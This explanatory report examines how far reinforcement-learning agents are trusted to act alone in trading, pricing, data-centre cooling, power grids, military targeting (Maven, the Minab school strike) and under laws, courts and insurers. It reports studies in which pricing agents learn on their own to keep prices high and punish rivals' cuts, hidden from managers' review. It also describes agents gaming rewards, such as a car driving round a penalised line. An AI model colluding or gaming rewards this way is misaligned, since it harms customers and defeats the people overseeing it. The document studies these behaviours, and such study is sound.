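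It is hard to give a trading agent wider authority, partly because the recorded markets it trains on don't react to its orders. An agent that practises on old prices may learn to sell far more than real buyers would take at those prices. Trading firms also bear much of the cost of their own errors. In 2012, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm about $460 million. The software didn't use reinforcement learning, but the loss gave every trading firm a reason to limit what its systems can do.

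### Agents that learn to keep prices high

A pricing agent can also harm people by doing its job well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simulated companies set prices with Q-learning, the method that estimates the return from each action. Each agent saw the last round's prices, chose one of 15 prices and received its profit as the reward. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result with

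$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where π̄ is the average profit per company after training, π with the index *N* is the profit under normal competition and π with the index *M* is the profit if the companies acted as a single monopoly. (In economics, π stands for profit, not a policy.) Competition would give a Δ of 0 and perfect collusion a Δ of 1. With two companies, the agents typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. With four, they still reached a little over half.

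The agents had learned to punish price cuts. In the main version of the simulation, each company earns 0.223 per round under competition and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A company that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 0.412 for one round, a gain of 0.075. But if the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn the competitive profit for one round before prices recover, the first company loses 0.114. Even discounted by 5% for the delay, that loss is larger than the gain. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other responded with a lower price, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

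The agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than a thousand years to play 500,000 rounds, so a company would have to train its agent in a simulation first, against rivals that may behave differently from the real ones. The result also depends on the algorithm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that agents set prices much closer to competitive levels when they also learned from what other prices would have earned.

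Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders had private information about an asset's value and learned to trade on it less aggressively, which raised all their profits. In some conditions, they sustained this by punishing any trader that became more aggressive. In others, they traded less aggressively because they had learned badly. An agent that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped trying such trades, and when all the agents made this mistake, they all profited. Prices then carried less information, and other investors were worse off.

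Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This fits the simulations, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers inferred adoption from how prices moved and couldn't see whether the software used reinforcement learning. Simple rules that quickly match a rival's price could also keep prices high.

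A company loses money when its trading agent fails, but it gains money at its customers' expense when its pricing agent learns to avoid competition, so commercial incentives don't discourage this behavior. Having a manager approve each price wouldn't help much either, because each one looks like an ordinary profitable price. The harm comes from how the agent would respond if a competitor cut its price, which the manager never sees because no competitor does.

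### From advice to control in data centres

In 2016, Google was using neural networks to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and human operators decided whether to apply them. Two years later, Google gave the software direct control. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had found it took too much effort to carry out the recommendations. The new system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. At one minute per decision, operators could still have approved them all, but it would have taken almost five hours a day.

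At each step, the system read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. It was therefore closer to a learned simulator combined with search than to a policy trained by trial and error, such as Gigaflow's. Average energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system collected more data.

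Google limited what the system could do on its own. The system rejected actions when its predictions were too uncertain, and the plant's own control system checked each command against limits that the operators had set. Operators could take back control at any time, and conventional rules took over automatically if something went wrong. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant could have used, which gave up some savings.

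This is human supervision with limits set in advance, which Whittlestone and colleagues doubted would always be enough. It is easier to trust in a cooling plant than on a road, partly because temperatures change over minutes, which gives people time to react. Google also pays for both the electricity and most of the damage from overheating, so it has little reason to stop requiring human approval before its system is reliable enough.

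Commercial buildings offer a larger market but less money per site. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learning controller at two sites with the building-equipment company Trane. It used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other. The old controllers had rarely used unusual settings, so there was little data on their effects, just as hospital records contain few examples of treatments that doctors avoid. A building that spends $200,000 a year on cooling would save about $20,000 at a 10% reduction, and those savings have to cover sensors, engineers and adapting the controller to the site. For many buildings, cost may therefore be a bigger obstacle than safety.

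### Power grids

Control of electricity grids has advanced less. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning could in theory distribute power more efficiently if operators could measure the important signals and the grid's behaviour didn't depend too much on unmeasured factors. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which agents keep a simulated network from overloading.

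*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype in a working control room at the electricity company of Jiangsu province in China. Every five minutes, the system received data from the live grid and calculated, in less than a second, how to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The researchers tested its answers on snapshots of the real grid. These tests show that it could find good actions, but not that it should be allowed to carry them out without approval.

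Power grids already contain devices that act without approval, such as protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. These relays follow fixed rules that engineers can check one by one. A learned policy that coordinates a whole region is much harder to check, and its mistakes could spread. A grid failure also harms the public, unlike a failure of the research tokamak in Lausanne. The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It cost the United States alone an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, much of which fell on households and businesses.

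Grid operators still require human approval, although the simple decision rule predicts that they would remove it early because so much of the loss falls on others. They probably keep it because they would gain little by removing it. Most run a regional monopoly, so they don't lose customers to a rival while an engineer considers a recommendation, and the wages of a few control-room staff are tiny compared with the cost of running the network.

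## What drives autonomy in weapons and military targeting?

Armed forces want autonomy more to act faster than an opponent and keep their own people out of danger than to save wages. A fighter pilot who waits for permission to evade a missile may not survive, whereas a grid operator loses little by waiting for an engineer. In the simple decision rule, delay is therefore the main drawback of requiring approval.

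The harm also falls on different people, because a mistaken strike can kill civilians abroad who are not the responsible government's customers or voters and can rarely sue it. The state bears a small share of that loss, mostly as political damage, so the rule predicts strong pressure to remove human approval. Commanders still have their own reason for caution, because an unreliable weapon can hit their troops.

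Jamming is another incentive for autonomy. Many drones send video to an operator who steers them by radio, and an opponent can drown out the signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. The operator typically still picks the target, and image-recognition software guides the drone over the last stretch. This software learns mainly from labelled pictures, not from rewards. Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming without autonomy, by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables.

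### What the suppliers gain

Government contracts give companies a commercial interest in military autonomy. The US software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform, under a Pentagon contract that Air Force Times puts at $1.3 billion. NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the US Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones. Each uncrewed jet will need software to fly it.

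*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, who says militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. A company that added them unasked would spend money on something that might not help it win the contract.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The clearest military use of deep reinforcement learning is in air combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight companies to enter agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated close-range fights. In 2020 the winning agent beat an expert human pilot (*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, 2024).

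*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the runner-up, an agent made up of several policies, each trained for one aspect of a fight, and a further policy trained to keep choosing among them. This agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. But the simulation favoured the machines. They received exact information about the opponent's position, which a real aircraft's sensors can't guarantee, and the winner relied on head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision.

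DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The dogfights started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph.

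Safety pilots supervised the AI from inside the X-62A and could switch it off at any moment, but they never had to during the dogfights. That record is short. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 13% per flight. The tests also didn't establish that the agent fights better than a person. The programme's manager told Breaking Defense (2024) that the team had mainly tested whether an AI could fly such manoeuvres safely, and that asking who won didn't capture this. Kohler describes the agents only as machine learning, but reinforcement learning very probably trained at least some of them, since the programme grew out of the 2020 trials.

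*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the X-62A still lacked, including real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since made progress on sensors. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In a parallel programme, engineers tested stricter rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

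DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet. A pilot stays in the cockpit, monitors the agent and can take control with a switch. The next phase is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft, and DARPA concedes that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI there. The Air Force wanted three research scenarios for the X-62A in 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

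Six years after an agent beat a pilot in simulation, the Air Force still puts a person in the cockpit of its test aircraft, which suggests it is not rushing to adopt autonomy. Deciding how much autonomy to allow will be harder with uncrewed jets, because their supervisor will be in another aircraft or on the ground, and an opponent who jams the link will prevent the supervisor from intervening.

### Maven recommends and officers decide

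Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture. It suggests targets and proposes which unit should attack and with what weapon, and an officer then approves the strike. Maven doesn't fly any aircraft itself. The project began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage with computer vision, and Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude in late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Reinforcement learning probably contributed to Claude's general abilities, but no public account describes Maven as a policy that learned from rewards to choose targets.

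The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare an opening attack in advance, so officers didn't have to review the targets at that rate. Even so, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one officer 500 hours at half an hour each, or 33 hours at two minutes each. The US had struck 13,000 targets after 38 days.

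Commanders value this speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, said AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. A military can maximise the number of targets struck, which is a proxy for success, without getting closer to winning.

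### The school in Minab

On the first day, US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The school had once been part of a naval compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and it later had a website and appeared on Google Maps. But the data the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command still labelled it a military target, according to The New York Times (2026).

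Early accounts blamed people. Officials told the newspaper in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reports also differ on Claude's role. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school as a target.

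In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a fuller account, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The failures they described were bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some Maven users expected the software to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the launch.

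Palantir denied that its software had caused the error. It told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting gaps in the intelligence, Torpey reports. The company has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

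These accounts overlap more than they conflict. People failed to update the record, and the same record could have misled officers working without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Maven could still have made the error harder to catch by leaving less time for checks or giving officers the impression that the software had done them. Separating these causes would require knowing how carefully officers examined this target and what they would have done with more time. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, and CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review.

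A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. President Trump had blamed Iran in March and later said nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Such a check could help if it draws on other data, such as recent images or public maps, but it will repeat the outdated database's mistakes if it relies on the same records. Evidence that AI protects civilians is also lacking from earlier campaigns. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's introduction there, although the timing alone doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise.

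### Anthropic's refusal

The day before the war began, the US government broke with Anthropic, whose model was running inside Maven. In 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded that suppliers allow every lawful use of their models, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

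In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

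Neither side said it wanted to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons at that point, but they disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon can argue that an elected government answers for military decisions and that a supplier's veto could disrupt an operation. Anthropic can argue that the developer knows its model's weaknesses best and that a promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law permits such weapons.

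On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement, which bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen the limit by changing its policy. Anthropic challenged the measures in court, but in May Klare reported that it was still barred from military work and that OpenAI and others had taken over its role. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said in a lawsuit in June that it had used Elon Musk's AI for strikes on Iran.

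Anthropic could therefore withhold its own model but couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying a similar one. The $200 million contract was a small sacrifice, equal to little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the supply-chain label threatened far more business. The case also goes against a simple version of the 2021 prediction, because the customer pressed for fewer limits and the supplier gave up sales to keep them. Even a supplier that sets limits may be unable to check whether its customer follows them, as Amodei's uncertainty about Minab illustrates.

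### Policies on human judgment

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

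The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and leave the rest to the weapon. The directive applies only to weapons, so it sets no minimum time for an officer to review a recommendation from Maven.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase makes clear whether a person must approve each strike, supervise the weapon or only order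 the operation. Maven's use in Iran would satisfy the American wording, since an officer approved the strikes.

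## Which laws, liabilities and insurers slow deployment, and do they work?

The Pentagon writes its own policy on human judgment and can waive parts of it, but companies face regulators, courts and insurers they don't control. The company that manages rented flats saves $5 per decision by dropping its dispatcher, and it comes out ahead if other people bear most of the extra damage. A regulator can change this result by forbidding the agent to act alone until it has passed a test. A court can make the company pay for more of the damage, and an insurer can charge for the risk in advance. Disclosure and audit laws can help all three by revealing how often the agent fails.

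### Approval before use

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to sell software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. IDx first had to test it on 900 patients at ten clinics. The software correctly identified 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and 90% of the others. It had learned from labelled images rather than through reinforcement learning.

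An approval rule can restrain even a company that would bear none of the damage, because the regulator weighs the risk instead. California's order that took Waymo's cars off freeways works the same way. But approval covers a particular version, which may soon be out of date. The FDA now lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future updates along with the product, so they don't have to apply again for each update. This works better for scheduled retraining than for a policy that keeps changing as it treats patients.

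### What Europe will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement in this category. Safety components of infrastructure such as electricity supply also count as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. Employers, banks and other users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

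In most cases this requires a person to supervise the system, but not to approve each decision. A bank could let an agent refuse loans on its own, as long as a competent employee could monitor it and step in. The Act requires approval mainly for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The GDPR, Europe's older data protection law, goes further in some respects. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and often entitles that person to human review.

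The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, will start on 2 August 2028.

The regulation also changes which systems count as safety components. Under its introductory notes, software intended solely for automation or performance optimisation has no "safety function". But the binding definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a learned controller that reduces a power station's energy use may well count if it could cause an explosion.

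The delay also gives suppliers a reason to launch early. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A supplier with a badly supervised hiring agent would therefore rather launch it in November 2027 than in January 2028. Developers that retrain their agents every few weeks may benefit less if regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

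Driverless cars mostly fall outside these duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle-safety law. The 2026 regulation treats machinery similarly, though the European Commission must add comparable requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

### Did lobbying cause the delay?

The EU's official explanation is that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The EU also cites consultations with unnamed stakeholders.

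In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

This sequence suggests that lobbying helped. But the standards were late, and companies can't easily meet unfinished requirements. The two explanations also overlap, since companies help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, found in 2025 that more than half of the responsible committee's members came from companies or consultancies, though that doesn't show that they slowed the work on purpose.

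### Laws for the largest developers

Three US states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most powerful AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

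| Rule | Start | Who must comply | Must a person approve an agent's decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | Suppliers and users of systems in listed fields | Rarely, but someone must be able to intervene |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of such models | No |
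| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Large developers of such models | No |
| White House accord | First deadlines in December 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | No |

SB 53 addresses autonomy only in relation to catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These include cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a repair agent allowed a flat to flood, the damage would fall far below that threshold.

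The state fines are also small. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines under the EU's high-risk rules can be much larger, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. Large developers probably comply with the state laws more to protect their reputations than to avoid the fines.

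The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) has no fines, though Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee should then check that these controls work. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

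Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

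Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the question is fair when each company hires its own auditor.

Disclosure works better when outsiders can use it to compare companies. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Journalists could use these reports to count Tesla's robotaxi crashes in Austin, but not to judge who was at fault.

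### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award was only about C$800, but California has since written the same principle into law with AB 316. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else shares the blame.

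Suppliers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose recruitment software many employers use. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent acting on the employers' behalf. In May 2025 the judge let age discrimination claims go forward as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

In August 2025 a Miami jury made a much larger award over a car with a driver in it. The car, a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, had killed one person and seriously injured another in 2019 while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla one third responsible, which made its share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Under the decision rule, Tesla's share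 of the loss was almost 190%. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury still put two thirds of the blame on the driver. After Uber's crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A company can therefore reduce its liability by keeping a person who takes the blame, even if that person can't realistically prevent an accident. A company that removes the driver loses this protection, so it has a reason to wait until the car is reliable.

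The effect of liability also depends on what victims have to prove. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish negligence, where a company pays only if it acted irresponsibly given harm it could have foreseen and prevented, from strict liability, where it pays even if it meant no harm. If ten tenants each suffer $5,000 of damage but only two can prove negligence, the company pays $10,000 under a negligence rule and $50,000 under strict liability.

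Europe is moving towards strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of defective software must pay for injuries and damage to private property. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The directive doesn't cover purely financial harm, such as an unfair refusal of a loan.

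### What insurers will cover

Liability insurers charge only for losses that a company might have to pay. Suppose an insurer charges 25% more than the expected claims. If the company that manages rented flats is liable for all the damage from wrong decisions, its premium is $6.25 per decision with the dispatcher and $31.25 without. Removing the dispatcher therefore adds $25 to the premium, far more than the $5 it saves. If the company is liable for only a tenth of the damage, removing the dispatcher adds only $2.50, so the company saves money overall.

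Insurance is more useful when a company is liable but couldn't pay. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars to prove they could pay $5 million in damages.

Some insurers are moving to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI tools such as chatbots and agents. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

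Much of this caution comes from the risk of correlated failures. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a supplier's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once.

Other insurers do sell cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by the start-up Armilla that pays if an AI tool performs much worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla has to assess the tool to price the policy, so the buyer also gets an outside check.

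Insurance exclusions make a large company more careful because it must pay the excluded claims itself, but a start-up with few assets can deploy its agent anyway and go bankrupt after an accident. There is still no good public evidence that premiums or exclusions have led companies to keep human approval.

### Reward Reports

To judge whether a harm was foreseeable, a court needs to know what the designers rewarded and which problems they had noticed. Gilbert and colleagues proposed recording this in a Reward Report. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a finished model, and datasheets, which describe its data. They would start a Reward Report before deployment and keep updating it afterwards. It has six parts:

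- **System details:** who is developing the system and when they deployed it.
- **Optimisation intent:** its goal, how the designers measure success, and how it might fail.
- **Institutional interface:** whom it affects and how they can seek redress.
- **Implementation:** the reward, algorithm, environment, data and known limitations.
- **Evaluation:** how the designers tested it and how far the tests apply to real use.
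- **Maintenance:** when they will review it, and a log of changes.

The designers of the Tartu driving policy would state in the report that the car loses reward for crossing a red line. They would log the discovery that it drove round the end of the line, along with any correction, and record the alternatives they had rejected. If a company deployed such a car without correcting the problem, an injured cyclist could use these "design receipts" to show that the company had known of the danger.

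The report should also explain how far ahead the agent counts rewards. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* warns that, depending on this horizon, an agent can push costs onto others. For example, a repair agent rewarded for low spending over one month would learn to postpone work that would prevent a leak next year.

Gilbert and colleagues later published sample reports on other people's systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, but no company appears to have adopted the format for its own products. Companies have little incentive to do so, because a complete report would help people sue them and might reveal trade secrets. Such a report would also be hard to write for a language model trained on many tasks, each with its own grader. Developers' system cards and risk reports contain some of the same information, but usually little about rewards.

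### Do institutions slow adoption anyway?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly even without special laws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades, particularly because safety-critical fields adopt it slowly. Companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change their procedures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of these limits are external, so an AI system can't overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

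Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones, which fits the early spread of agents in software.

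Hospitals provide some of the strongest evidence against the claim that adoption is slow. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, without FDA review. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the tool at a Michigan hospital system and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it to show how badly a model can perform in practice, but its adoption also shows that hospitals can introduce a model before they know whether it works.

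Hospitals have continued to adopt AI. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter article for intensive-care staff, cites a trade publication's figure of about 250 AI tools at CommonSpirit Health, which runs more than 150 hospitals. Epic has also improved its sepsis tool. The original scored 0.63 in Michigan, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version.

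But these hospitals mostly adopted tools without letting them make decisions. Epic's tool raises an alert, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. Clinicians who distrust such alerts may acknowledge them just to dismiss them. The slow progress of Utah's prescription system and of learned treatment policies fits the thesis much better, because both would take decisions away from doctors.

The Pentagon, a large bureaucracy, adopted Maven for life-and-death decisions, although officers still approved the strikes. Commanders who wanted faster strikes had little reason to refuse it. Institutions therefore slow AI down only if somebody in them has both the power to refuse and a reason to do so.

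### What restraint costs

Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They cite bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars despite the cars' better safety record. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether regulators could make testing faster. Waymo's record supports their claim about the safety of self-driving cars on city streets, but not yet on freeways.

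Regulators can also be too cautious. If they approve a dangerous system, reporters can name its victims, but reporters can't name the people whom a delayed system would have saved. Companies have the opposite bias, since they earn nothing from a system they hold back.

Approval can also concentrate the market. Suppose getting an agent approved costs $5 million, and the agent saves its users $5 per decision. If a supplier's customers make ten million decisions a year, the savings cover that cost in about five weeks. At 100,000 decisions a year, that takes ten years, and the supplier will probably give up. The White House accord could also favour incumbents. Its six signatories agreed to develop safety standards together and accepted that lawmakers might eventually codify the accord's measures, so they may shape the rules for their future competitors.

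Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold. But a small company's repair agent can flood a flat as easily as a large company's, and the small company is less likely to be able to pay for the damage.
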